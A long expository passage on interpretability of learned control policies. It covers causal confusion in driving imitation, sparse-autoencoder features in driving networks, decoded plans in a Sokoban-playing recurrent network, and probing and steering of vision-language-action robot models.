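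In the recordings, the driver's previous action controls the light and also predicts the next action, since a driver who is braking usually keeps braking. Behaviour cloning learns p(a | light), the probability of an action given that the light is on. Driving requires p(a | do(light)), the probability of that action if somebody switched the light on by hand. The two differ, but an ordinary open-loop test can't distinguish them because held-out recordings contain the same correlation as the training data.

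To measure the effect, de Haan and colleagues took five standard control tasks and games and gave the network its previous action as an extra input. In the Atari games, this was a small digit in the corner of the screen. Networks with and without the extra input all had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. When the networks controlled the tasks themselves, those with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform equally well, or never did. In Pong, the network with the digit had the lower error on the demonstrations but scored worse in play.

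In a driving experiment in the video game GTA V, a network that received the car's recent path predicted the recorded actions better than one that didn't, but it drove only 54% as far and needed more than twice as many interventions.

**The remedy.** de Haan and colleagues' solution is to find out by experiment which parts of the observation the policy should use. Suppose the observation consists of n separate factors, X = (X₁, …, Xₙ), such as a pedestrian's position or the state of the brake light. A mask G, a list of n zeros and ones, marks the factors that the policy may use. One network learns the policies for all 2ⁿ masks together:

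π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

Here ⊙ multiplies the two lists item by item, which removes every factor whose mask entry is zero. Each training example gets a random mask. The method then runs the policy under different masks, records the total reward each time, and fits a linear regression of reward on the mask. It keeps the factors with positive weights, which improved the behaviour, and drops the rest. In another version, a human expert says what to do in the situations where the masked policies disagree most.

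Running the policies this way brought performance close to that of networks without the extra information, after only tens of trials on the two simplest tasks. In Pong, the chosen mask kept the ball and paddles and dropped the digit. The result is also easier to inspect, because a factor with a zero in the mask cannot affect the action.

However, the method needs each number in X to stand for one factor, and the numbers in hidden states generally don't. When de Haan and colleagues rotated the observation in one task so that each number mixed several factors, the average reward fell from −137 to −145, and from −140 to −165 in the version with expert advice. For the Atari games, they first had to train another network to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers, which itself reduced performance somewhat. Letting dozens of half-tested policies drive in traffic to see which does best would be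 unsafe, so a car would need a good simulator.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that de Haan and colleagues tested their remedy only in simplified settings, with the misleading clue added on purpose. It focuses on the common case where a network that sees recent history repeats its last action, and proposes a remedy that works from recordings alone. The problem persists in newer systems. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) blames causal confusion for the gap between good open-loop results and poor closed-loop driving. Its system, which relies less on the expert's exact path during training, succeeded in 48.6% of the closed-loop scenarios in the Bench2Drive benchmark, more than earlier methods. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) redesigns the network so that the car's own motion is harder to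 use as a shortcut. As of November 2026, *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) still calls shortcut learning an open challenge in end-to-end driving.

### Sparse features in a single-camera network

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) looked at hidden states instead of pixels. They built a compact driving network for this purpose, the Simple Monocular Trajectory Scorer (SMTS). Its inputs are an image from the front camera, the car's motion over the past four seconds, and the route intent, a label indicating whether to go straight, left or right.

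A frozen, pretrained vision network turns the image into a 32 × 32 grid of patches with 384 numbers each. A linear map turns the motion history and route intent, 99 numbers in all, into a list of 384 numbers called the query. Four transformer blocks then update the query, each mixing in information from the image patches. The network generates 50 candidate paths from the final query, each five seconds long. A scoring head estimates how far each path is from the one the human driver took, and the network picks the path with the lowest estimate. The image can influence that choice only through the query, so the query is a natural place to look for that influence.

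Gagvani and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the query after each block. Theirs has no penalty for active features and simply limits how many there can be:

z = ReLU(TopK(Wx, k))

Here x is the normalised query and W holds the encoder's weights. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, for example, Wx = (0.9, −0.2, 0.4, 0.7) becomes (0.9, 0, 0, 0.7). ReLU then sets any remaining negative values to zero. In SMTS, at most 24 of 384 features are active at once.

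To group the features, the team recorded which ones were active in each of 106,360 scenes and linked any two whose on-off patterns had a correlation of at least 0.35. This produced four clusters, and the scenes that activated them most showed slow straight driving (64 features), slow left turns (36), fast straight driving (34) and slow right turns (27). At a threshold of 0.20, nearly all the features merged into one cluster, but a grouping method that needs no threshold put 94.3% of the features in the same groups as the 0.35 threshold did.

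Assigning each scene to its most active cluster recovers the route intent with 98.3% accuracy. But route intent and the car's recent speed are network inputs that go directly into the query, so the clusters mainly show that the autoencoder preserved these inputs in an orderly form. Always answering "straight" would also be right for between 78% and 89% of scenes. That is the share of straight scenes needed for the accuracies on straight scenes (99.8%), left turns (92.9%) and right turns (86.4%) to average 98.3%.

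Gagvani and colleagues measured how much the image contributes to the network's features. They ran 9,000 images through the network with every combination of three route intents and two motion histories, one for a stopped car and one for a car moving at about 6 m/s. The image alone explained 14.3% of the variance in the features. Its interactions with the other inputs, where the effect of one input depends on another, explained a further 18.5%. For example, an oncoming car may matter only if the route turns left. The remaining two thirds came from route intent and motion history alone. These shares depend on the combinations tested, and swapping "left" for "right" or a moving car for a stopped one is a large change.

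The edited images are better evidence that the network responds to the road. A vision-language model proposed a change to a scene, such as turning a green light red, and an image-editing model made it. This produced 615 edited images from 1,000 scenes, which the team ran through the network with the route intent and motion history unchanged. In one example, turning the light red strongly shifted a few features and changed the chosen path from driving on to a full stop. This shows that the light's colour affected the path, which a heat map alone would not show. The method requires the editor to change nothing else, but in one image, adding a stop sign also removed parked cars. In another image, the added stop sign was clearly visible but barely shortened the path.

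**Steering single features.** The team also raised individual features by hand and let the rest of the network run. Some features worked almost like controls. For example, raising feature 137 increased braking in all 64 scenes where it was naturally most active. This feature belongs to the cluster for fast straight driving, so no one would have predicted the braking from its cluster label.

If such labels were faithful, raising a feature that becomes more active when a light turns red should also increase braking. Across red lights, stop signs and pedestrians, the change in a feature's activity predicted the direction of its effect on braking 61% of the time, where guessing would give about half, and the correlation between the two was only 0.17. Raising a feature changed the path's curvature in the direction its normal activity suggested in only 40% of cases. This mismatch resembles the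 reversed movement feature in π0.5 and is a good reason to test a feature's effect before trusting its label.

Gagvani and colleagues then used the features to correct the network, through a small add-on that reads them and adjusts the scores of the 50 candidate paths. This cut the average error of the selected path by 3.44%, or about 5 cm on the 1.40 m error they report for SMTS. The same add-on cut the error by 2.74% when it read the raw query, and by 2.86% when it had an encoder of the same shape that started from random weights. Most of the improvement therefore comes from having the add-on, whichever of these inputs or encoders it uses.

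All of these results are open-loop, as Gagvani and colleagues acknowledge. When the light turned red, the network output a path that stops, but no car followed it. SMTS also takes the vehicle's recent motion as input, and in the GTA V experiment this kind of input improved predictions but worsened driving. Only a closed-loop test could show whether SMTS has the same weakness.

### Tracing a score to its cause

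Another 2026 study, *Driving the Wrong Way*, applies sparse autoencoders to GTRS and iPad, two existing networks that choose among candidate paths. GTRS gives each path separate scores for criteria such as avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area, obeying traffic lights and making progress. The study places the autoencoder just before the scoring stage, so that a feature's influence can be traced to a particular score. It names features by inspecting the scenes that activate them most. Several respond to a car ahead and differ by its distance, type or colour. One responds to yellow road markings at left turns.

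To test whether a feature causally affects a score f, the study first makes a quick estimate by multiplying the score's sensitivity to the feature by the feature's distance from its average, (∂f/∂zᵢ)(zᵢ − z̄ᵢ). For each of the features with the largest estimates, it then sets the feature to its average, recomputes the score and records how much it changes.

The "car ahead" features influenced every score, including the one for obeying traffic lights. *Driving the Wrong Way* attributes this to the training data, in which a close car in front often means a queue at a junction. When a candidate path would have hit the car ahead, these features affected the collision scores much more strongly, as they should.

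The intervention establishes that the traffic-light score depends on these features. The claim that the score depends on the car ahead is weaker because it also relies on the features' names, and the scenes that activate a feature most may contain traffic lights as well. Editing the car out of the image and leaving the light in place would separate their effects. Removing iPad's rear camera changed none of the features, so whatever they represent, the network appears not to use that camera at all.

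The study also switched off three GTRS features selected for their influence on the scores. This raised the overall driving score on the NAVSIM benchmark from 0.496 to 0.593. The fairer comparison is with the original network's 0.524, because inserting the autoencoder had lowered performance slightly. With the features off, the planned paths stayed on the drivable area more often and had fewer collisions, but the progress score fell from 0.638 to 0.538.

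The size of the gain is hard to interpret because changing the autoencoder's size alone moved the same overall score between 0.418 and 0.552. Switching off three random features would be a useful comparison. *Driving the Wrong Way* calls the result better "closed-loop behavior", although it classes NAVSIM as an open-loop benchmark. It also describes the three features by their effect on the scores, not by what they represent in the scene, so an engineer could apply this repair without knowing what the network had been getting wrong.

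## A hidden plan in a Sokoban-playing network

Researchers have recovered only fragments of how the driving networks work, such as a feature that increases braking. They have got much further with a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a target. The player cannot pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the level unsolvable, and good play requires looking ahead. Nobody built a planner into this network, but a simple probe can predict from its hidden states where the boxes will go, often dozens of moves in advance.

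### The network and its training

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced the network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions and training adjusts its weights towards those that earn more reward. In the usual set-up, the network earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and loses 0.1 for every step. It gets neither the rules of the game nor a procedure for trying out moves in advance.

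The DRC's hidden state has the same layout as the board. In the version that researchers have studied most, each of three layers holds 32 numbers, called channels, for every square. A layer updates each square using that square and its neighbours, and the whole stack runs three times before each move. If i is the encoded view of the board and s the hidden state, then

sₜ = f(f(f(sₜ₋₁, iₜ), iₜ), iₜ)

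Each application of f is a tick. The state carries over to the next move, so the network can continue an unfinished computation.

After a billion training steps, the DRC solved 99% of the test levels. I2A, an agent designed around simulating future moves, solved 84%. The DRC also solved more levels when it had extra ticks before its first move. Guez and colleagues took these results as signs of planning, but they looked only at behaviour, which a large enough set of rules of thumb might also produce.

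### Reading the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan inside the network. Because a push affects only neighbouring squares, they guessed that the network plans square by square, and they defined two concepts for each square. One is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, and the other is the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. The correct labels come from what the agent does later in the level, so a probe that gets them right is predicting behaviour.

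Bush and colleagues' smallest probe reads the 32 numbers at one square in one layer and has only 32 × 5 = 160 weights. Plain accuracy would be misleading because most squares have the label "never", so they used the macro F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms for each label and then averages the five results. A probe that always answers "never" scores below 0.2.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the board itself, and it did far worse than the probes on the hidden state. Giving a probe a 3 × 3 patch of squares helped the board probe a lot but the hidden-state probe very little, which suggests that the network stores what will happen at each square at that square's own position. A linear probe on a patch of the board cannot plan, so the hidden-state probes' better results show only that the network has computed something beyond what is visible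 in that patch.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC and tested similar probes on harder levels. They left out the first five steps of each level, when the plan is still forming. The probes' F1 scores were 86% for box directions and 72% for agent directions. The box probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

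### How the plan develops

The decoded box directions, drawn on the board as arrows, form routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In one level, the first decoded plan sent a box down a corridor to the nearest target. That route was short, but the box would have blocked the corridor and left the agent unable to get behind it. Over the next few ticks, the network replaced this plan with a longer route that worked.

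The researchers designed the levels in these examples to make plans easy to see, but the decoded plans also improved on average across a larger set of levels. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. The probes' F1 scores rose over those ticks, so the decoded plan came closer to what the agent went on to do. During training, the network began to benefit from extra time at about the stage when the two concepts became readable.

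This helps explain why the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that most of these circles begin in the first five steps of a level. On hard levels, the decoded plan had an F1 score of 51% when a circle began, against 68% at comparable moments without one, and the plan then improved faster than usual. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. Walking in circles apparently gives the network time to finish its plan, which nobody could have established from a video of the game.

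*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to other recurrent networks by applying the probes of Bush and colleagues to a two-layer and a four-layer network, each of which ran only once per move. The two-layer network's plan was less complete at first, but it caught up over the next few moves, and the two networks played almost equally well.

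### Making the agent follow another plan

To test whether the network uses the plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. They added the probe's "never" direction to the hidden state at squares on the short route, and the direction for the desired move at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels of each type, all rotations and reflections of 25 designs.

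| Layer edited | Agent's own path: probe directions | Agent's own path: random directions | Box's route: probe directions | Box's route: random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions worked more often than one might expect, and their results varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so some must have worked most of the time. Disturbing the short route is apparently sometimes enough to divert the agent. The box edits in layer 3 are the most convincing, because random directions almost never worked there.

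Taufeeque and colleagues set a harder test in 2024. They used standard difficult levels, edited only the current square, and checked whether the next move changed as intended. Box edits worked 49% of the time on average, or 82% if success meant getting the box to move in any one of the three other directions without an obvious dead end. Edits to the agent's direction worked only 7% and 21% of the time by the same two measures. When the editing stopped, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it. These results are compatible with those of Bush and colleagues, who edited the whole short route, at every step, in levels where the alternative also led to a solution.

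### From channels to an algorithm

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that many single channels can be read on their own, without a probe that combines all the numbers at a square. Suppose a box must go down two squares and then right two. A "down" channel is strongly active at the two squares where the box will move down, and a "right" channel is strongly active at the two where it will move right. Some channels hold moves for roughly the next ten steps and others hold later ones, so the network can store two pushes that cross the same square at different times.

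Readable channels are less surprising in the DRC than they would be in a transformer's residual stream. The DRC multiplies its hidden state element by element, so rotating that state would change what the network does.

With the channels labelled, the researchers could read the algorithm from the kernels, the small grids of weights that the network applies at every square. It works roughly as follows:

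1. Kernels that read the board activate path channels next to boxes and targets.
2. Extension kernels copy this activity to the next square, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Weaker kernels add turns, so a path tends to go straight until something blocks it.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The extension kernels carry these back along the path and erase it, which lets another route grow.
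4. If two directions compete at one square, each suppresses the other until the stronger wins.
5. Further channels pick out the move at the agent's own square and pass it to the output.

The researchers tested several of these steps by intervening in the network. When they forced the negative values at obstacles to be positive, the neighbouring piece of path remained in 85% of cases for the long-term channels and 49% for the short-term ones. When they cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

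Directly editing the box and agent channels changed the next move as intended 88% of the time, and editing the channels for the next action did so about 99% of the time. Taufeeque and colleagues say the results for probes were weaker because probes also give weight to channels that only correlate with the plan.

The account also revealed that the network chooses whichever route connects first, although the training reward favors short routes by deducting points for every step. The first route to connect is usually the shorter one, because paths grow one square at a time. The researchers got the network to choose a 13-square route over a 7-square one by starting it with both routes partly built, each two squares from completion.

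On boards much larger than those used in training, path activity faded before it reached the other end. This understanding of the network suggested a fix, which was to multiply the weights that maintain the hidden state by 1.2. The network could then solve a 40 × 40 level that it had previously failed to solve, although larger factors could make its plans chaotic.

### How much the account covers

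The network has 96 channels, and the researchers classed 59 of them as carrying the plan. Erasing what those 59 had stored from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen plan channels. Most of the long-term planning therefore depends on the 59 plan channels.

Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless call their reverse-engineering partial. They could not label 21 channels. The clean kernel patterns they show are averages, and most individual kernels are messier. The researchers also cannot explain what makes the network push one box part of the way, work on another and then return to the first. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle, sometimes switches the plan for no apparent reason. An inspector can therefore usually read the network's current plan, but cannot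 always explain it. The main structures did appear in four more networks that the researchers trained from different random starts.

Researchers also disagree somewhat about what to call the process. Bush and colleagues describe it as a search that evaluates plans. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search explicitly, because they could find no representation of each plan's value. Their 2025 account is closer to Bush and colleagues' view, because in it the strength of a path's activity partly represents that plan's value.

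In other networks, a readable plan may not determine the output, so predicting the output from the plan can give the wrong answer. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which can choose a move without any external search. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final output was different. The network still represented the later moves of the winning line, and these representations still influenced the output, but the last layers shifted towards safer play and overrode them. Steering the network away from safer play recovered the winning move in 71.7% of these puzzles.

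### What a camera-driven robot lacks

The Sokoban result depended on guessing the right concepts in advance. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) offers some evidence of how hard that is. Du and Chung, who also worked on the Sokoban study with Bush, gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and the research question but not the findings, which they had divided into 11 parts. The best system recovered 75.8% of the findings, though it missed that the network plans from both ends. The other systems recovered between 6% and 19%, apparently because they chose unsuitable concepts to probe for early on. The best score may overstate that system's ability, since its underlying models date from 2026 and their training data could have included the 2025 paper.

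Sokoban's board made it easier to guess how the network might store a plan. With 64 squares and four moves, a plan can be written down using five possible labels for each square, one for each move and one for no move. A robot arm moves through continuous space, and its commands are joint velocities, so a researcher has to invent the units in which a plan might be stored. The DRC also keeps separate numbers for each square, so Bush and colleagues knew where to look. A robot model lacks this fixed match between image and location when its camera moves, because each patch of the image then shows a different part of the table.

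Researchers could also use Sokoban's known rules to expect that plans would be local, build levels with exactly two routes, and recognise dead ends. A robot arm, however, has to deal with friction, slipping and objects it cannot see. Bush and colleagues also gave their network a complete, symbolic description of the board, so it didn't have to solve a perception problem. A robot's network could misjudge where a bowl is, and its decoded plan could still be sensible for that wrong location.

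Size is another obstacle. Taufeeque and colleagues could inspect all 96 channels by eye in a network of 1.29 million weights, whereas OpenVLA's layers together have about 135,000 hidden numbers. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a second type of network that plays Sokoban, and preliminary signs of it in one that plays a version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

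Robots keep one of these advantages, because the Sokoban labels came from what the agent did next, and any logged robot run shows where the gripper went next. But a robot policy may contain less of a plan to find. Sokoban rewards a network for looking dozens of moves ahead, whereas a policy like π0.5-DROID learns largely by copying demonstrations and outputs about one second of movement at a time.

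## Robot models that encode an instruction without following it

The plan that researchers decoded from the Sokoban network usually matched the moves that followed, but a robot model's actions can differ from the instruction decoded from it. In experiments published in 2026, researchers used probes to identify the requested object from a model's hidden states almost perfectly, even when the arm went to a different object.

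### The parts of a VLA

π0.5 combines two transformers. The first is PaliGemma, a pretrained vision-language model with about three billion weights. The second, called the action expert, is narrower and generates the motion.

The model receives an instruction such as "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket" through PaliGemma. It splits the text into words or pieces of words, called tokens, and divides each camera image into patches, which also become tokens. Each layer updates a hidden state for every token. It also computes a key, which determines how strongly other tokens draw on that token, and a value, which is the information they receive. The hidden state for "ketchup" can therefore take in information from the patches that show a bottle.

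The action expert starts with a chunk of random numbers and turns it into a motion over several steps, a method called flow matching. Each step is

A ← A + δ · v(A, τ, o, l)

Here A is the chunk of actions, and τ rises from 0 to 1 as the noise becomes a usable motion. The expert computes the change v from the current chunk, the observation o and the instruction l. With ten steps, δ is 0.1. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports that the π0.5 expert draws on PaliGemma's tokens at every layer. The instruction can affect the motion only through those tokens' keys and values. The image patches also supply keys and values, and training rewards the expert for matching the demonstrated motion, whether it relies on the instruction or the image.

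OpenVLA has no separate action module, and its language model outputs each action as a sequence of seven tokens. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 has a vision-language module followed by a second transformer that turns noise into actions. FastWAM and LingBot-VA are world-action models, which learn to predict future video as well as actions. LingBot-VA still predicts video frames when it controls a robot, while FastWAM does so only in training.

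### Requesting another object

In many robot datasets, a given scene always comes with the same task, so a policy can learn what to do from the image alone and still score well.

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four models on LIBERO-Object, a set of ten simulated scenes in which an arm has to put one grocery item in a basket. They kept the scene and the robot's starting position fixed and changed one noun in the instruction, for example from "ketchup" to "milk", so that the instruction no longer matched the scene's original task. Each scene contained five alternative objects, all visible, within reach and present in the training data. With the original instructions, the models succeeded in at least 98% of trials. The researchers then repeated the test with π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 on real robots in six scenes.

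The table gives the percentage of trials in which the arm made a committed approach to an object and the percentage in which it completed the task with that object.

| Setting | Model | Approached requested object | Completed task with it | Approached original object | Completed task with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0 | 11.5 | 86.5 | 69.5 |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
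| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 95.0 |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8 | 1.3 | 96.3 | 84.4 |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8 | 5.8 | 80.8 | 74.2 |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 94.2 | 90.8 |

Picking one of the six simulated objects at random would have selected the requested one 17% of the time, more often than any of these models did. FastWAM put the wrong item in the basket in 95% of trials, so poor motor control doesn't explain the result. Learning to predict video didn't help. These models wrongly relied on cues in the scene, much as the driving network wrongly relied on the dashboard light as a cue to brake.

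The models did respond to language, however. Jiang and colleagues also replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, such as one about a rusty umbrella, and counted how often the robot still completed the original task. π0.5's success rate fell from 98.2% to 64.9% on LIBERO-Object and from 98.0% to 11.7% on LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks take place in the same scene, so the image cannot indicate which one to do.

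Grant and colleagues found the same pattern with an empty instruction. π0.5 completed 31.6% of LIBERO-Object trials but 5.8% of LIBERO-Goal trials. Results varied widely between models. Without an instruction on LIBERO-Object, OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, succeeded 96% of the time, while SmolVLA, a small VLA, never did. A strange or missing instruction can evidently disrupt a motion without sending the arm to another object, so sensitivity to wording is weak evidence that a robot follows instructions.

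The importance of an input can also change during a single task. Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, replaced OpenVLA-OFT's camera images, joint readings or instruction during selected stages of a movement and let the robot continue. The input that contributed most to success changed between stages in 25 of 30 LIBERO tasks.

### What the hidden states contain

Jiang and colleagues trained linear probes on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 to test whether the models had encoded the new request at all. The probes identified the requested object with essentially perfect accuracy, both before and after the models' fine-tuning on the robot tasks. They identified the scene almost as well.

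These scores are less surprising than they seem, because each probe read the average hidden state over the instruction's own tokens. Each transformer layer adds to a token's existing representation, so the word "milk" stays easy to recover at its own position. A text search of the instruction would have done equally well. The probes show that the model kept the word, but not that it connected the word to the carton on the table. The data sets were also small, with 60 combinations of scene and object in simulation and 36 on the real robot.

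Jiang and colleagues next estimated how much the instruction contributed to the motion. For each action position i and each source token j, they added up the attention-weighted values over all layers to get a vector eᵢⱼ. The token's share is the length of that vector relative to the others:

sᵢⱼ = ‖eᵢⱼ‖ / Σₖ ‖eᵢₖ‖

For π0.5, instruction tokens accounted for 25.6–27.9% of the total on LIBERO, about 1.7% on RoboTwin 2.0 (a benchmark for two-armed robots), and 9.7% on the real robot. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 18.5–23.4%, about 12%, and 13.5%, in the same order. Images or readings of the robot's own state accounted for larger shares.

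A small share is hard to interpret because the share evidently doesn't track how much the outcome depends on the words. Replacing the instruction with a random sentence cut π0.5's success by about a third on both RoboTwin, where the instruction's share was 1.7%, and LIBERO-Object, where it was around a quarter. One short word can determine which of two objects the robot should act on while contributing little to the thousands of numbers that describe how the arm should move.

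The comparison between the models before and after fine-tuning offers a better clue. Jiang and colleagues broke π0.5's instruction states down into 12 components and measured how much of each component's variation they could predict from the scene, from the requested object, and from both together. The part that only the scene explains is

U_scene = R²(scene and object) − R²(object)

and the part that only the object explains is the same with the two swapped. After fine-tuning, every component had a larger scene part and a smaller object part, at every layer they analysed from the second onwards. GR00T N1.7 changed in a similar way. The name of the object was still there, but the scene now accounted for more of the variation in the same hidden states.

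In another example from Jiang and colleagues, the instruction changed from "tomato sauce" to "BBQ sauce", but the attention from the new words stayed on the tomato sauce, which the arm then grasped. They state that none of these analyses establishes a causal mechanism for the failure. The shift towards scene identity fits the behaviour well, but they didn't reverse it to see whether the robot would then follow the request.

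### Finding where the instruction takes effect

Copying hidden states from one run into another can locate the instruction's influence more directly. Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, did this with OpenVLA on LIBERO-Goal. They ran the model on the same image with two instructions, c and d, and copied part of the hidden state from the d run into the c run. To measure the effect, they used

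ρ = (LD − LD_c) / (LD_d − LD_c)

where LD is the difference between the model's scores for the two runs' first action tokens. A value of 0 means that the copy changed nothing, and 1 means that it switched the first token's preference completely.

Copying the instruction tokens gave a ρ of 0.94 at layer 8, 0.69 at layer 12 and 0.18 from layer 16 on. Copying the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces its first action token, gave 0.04 at layer 8 and 0.77 from layer 16 on. The information that determines the first action token therefore moves from the instruction tokens to the last token of the prompt between layers 12 and 16.

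Editing the model's hidden states while the robot was moving changed its task only at some layers. Adding a fixed vector to the instruction tokens at layer 8 switched the arm to the other task in 12 of 18 runs. Between layers 12 and 20, adding fixed vectors or copying a hidden state only once failed in all 158 runs. OpenVLA outputs its seven action tokens one after another, and the later ones can still draw on the unedited instruction, so changing only the first has little effect on the movement. When Srivastava and Aqlan copied the hidden state for every action token at layer 24, the arm switched tasks in 15 of 18 runs. Each of the smaller tests used three pairs of tasks in one simulated scene, and a method that failed in all 18 runs could still have a success rate as high as 18%.

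Grant and colleagues studied five VLAs and one policy without language in more than 420,000 runs. For models with two parts, they tested what each part contributes. In one experiment, they recorded π0.5's hidden states during task A. They then gave the robot a different scene and instruction, and at every step replaced the hidden states in the last two layers of the action expert with the recorded ones. The robot's motion followed task A in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. The same test gave 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA, where 50% would mean that the motion resembled the two tasks equally often.

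The researchers repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a real UR10e arm. The injected task replaced the requested one in 26 of 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other, compared with almost none for random vectors of the same size. When they moved the object 10–15 cm from its position in the recording, the arm went to the old position in all 50 runs and closed its gripper there, even when the spot was empty.

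Grant and colleagues conclude that the action expert holds a "motor program" tied to fixed positions in the workspace. The experiment gives only limited support for this. Almost nothing after the last two of the π0.5 expert's 18 layers could respond to the camera, so overwriting those two layers comes close to replaying recorded motor commands. Without the injection, the same robot went to the displaced object, so it normally uses the image to find its target. In simulation, however, the override persisted when the researchers halved the injection's strength, which leaves part of the current computation in place.

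The researchers' evidence on the language part is stronger. In one experiment, π0.5 succeeded in 6% of LIBERO-Goal trials when given an empty instruction. When the researchers inserted PaliGemma hidden states recorded with the correct instruction, it succeeded in 80%, close to its normal 90%. Editing the hidden states only at the instruction positions also restored the choice of goal in four of the five VLAs, while random edits and edits from the wrong task did not. In SmolVLA, injecting another task's states into the expert sent the arm to the wrong place, but injecting them into the language part mostly made the arm stall.

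These models can therefore act on instructions. In the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, a familiar scene seems to have influenced the models' actions more than the instruction did.

### Steering single neurons and features

Other researchers have looked for smaller controls inside a VLA. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, used the feed-forward step of each transformer layer, which adds up fixed vectors:

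FFN(x) = f₁(x)w₁ + f₂(x)w₂ + … + fₘ(x)wₘ

Comparing a vector wᵢ with the model's vocabulary shows which words the vector makes more likely. For example, Häon and colleagues picked 10 or 20 vectors that made words related to "fast" more likely, and set their activations fᵢ to a fixed number while the robot ran. This method needs no additional training data.

In OpenVLA, on ten long simulated tasks, the "fast" vectors produced 28% more arm movement on average than the "slow" ones. The team also tested π0-FAST, a relative of π0.5, on a UR5 arm that moved a toy penguin into a basket and a toy seal onto a plate. Over ten runs each, the "low" vectors gave the lowest paths and the "slow" vectors the smallest steps, and both had more effect than adding the same word to the instruction. The "high" and "fast" vectors gave results much like no intervention. In the speed test, the robot executed only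 the unsteered actions, so the steered speeds are open-loop predictions.

Häon and colleagues warn that the words associated with a vector are an imperfect guide to its effect on behaviour. A group of "slow" vectors may mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and a vector that means "up" in one model or task may have a different effect in another.

Sparse autoencoders don't need to start from words. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) trained them on π0.5 and OpenVLA. They classified the features by statistics such as the share of recorded episodes in which a feature is active and how often it switches on within an episode. A general feature for grasping, for instance, switches on briefly in many scenes, while a memorised one stays on through a single episode or a few similar ones.

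The large majority of features were memorised sequences from particular demonstrations. Fine-tuning on small robot datasets increased the memorisation, while training on larger and more varied data produced more general features. In simulation, steering the general features changed the robot's behaviour in line with their meaning, across different tasks and scenes. But the boundary between memorised and general features is not sharp. One feature responded most strongly to grasping chess pieces in one office and more weakly to chess boards elsewhere. Labelling it "chess piece" would hide how much it depends on the room.

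Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, selected features by the robot's movements instead. Their method finds key moments in the path of the gripper, such as a grasp or a release, groups similar moments, and ranks features by how sharply their activity changes around them. To test a feature, they set it to zero and added only the resulting difference to the hidden state:

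h′ = h + Dec(z′) − Dec(z)

Here Dec is the autoencoder's decoder, z is the original list of features, and z′ is the edited list. Whatever the autoencoder does not capture stays in h.

The effect of removing features depended heavily on the model. In OpenVLA's last layer, removing one top-ranked feature at a time lowered the average success rate from 68.0% to 48.8%, while removing random features made no real difference. In π0.5's PaliGemma part, removing top-ranked features lowered success by at most 2.8 percentage points, whichever ranking was used. In π0.5's action expert, removing a single top-ranked feature usually lowered success from 96% to almost zero, while removing random features lowered it by 0.7 to 23.4 points. Jin and colleagues interpret the collapse as a sign that many movements depend on the same features. Removing features selected for events in one task harmed other tasks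 about as much, so the results don't support labelling any of them "the grasp feature".

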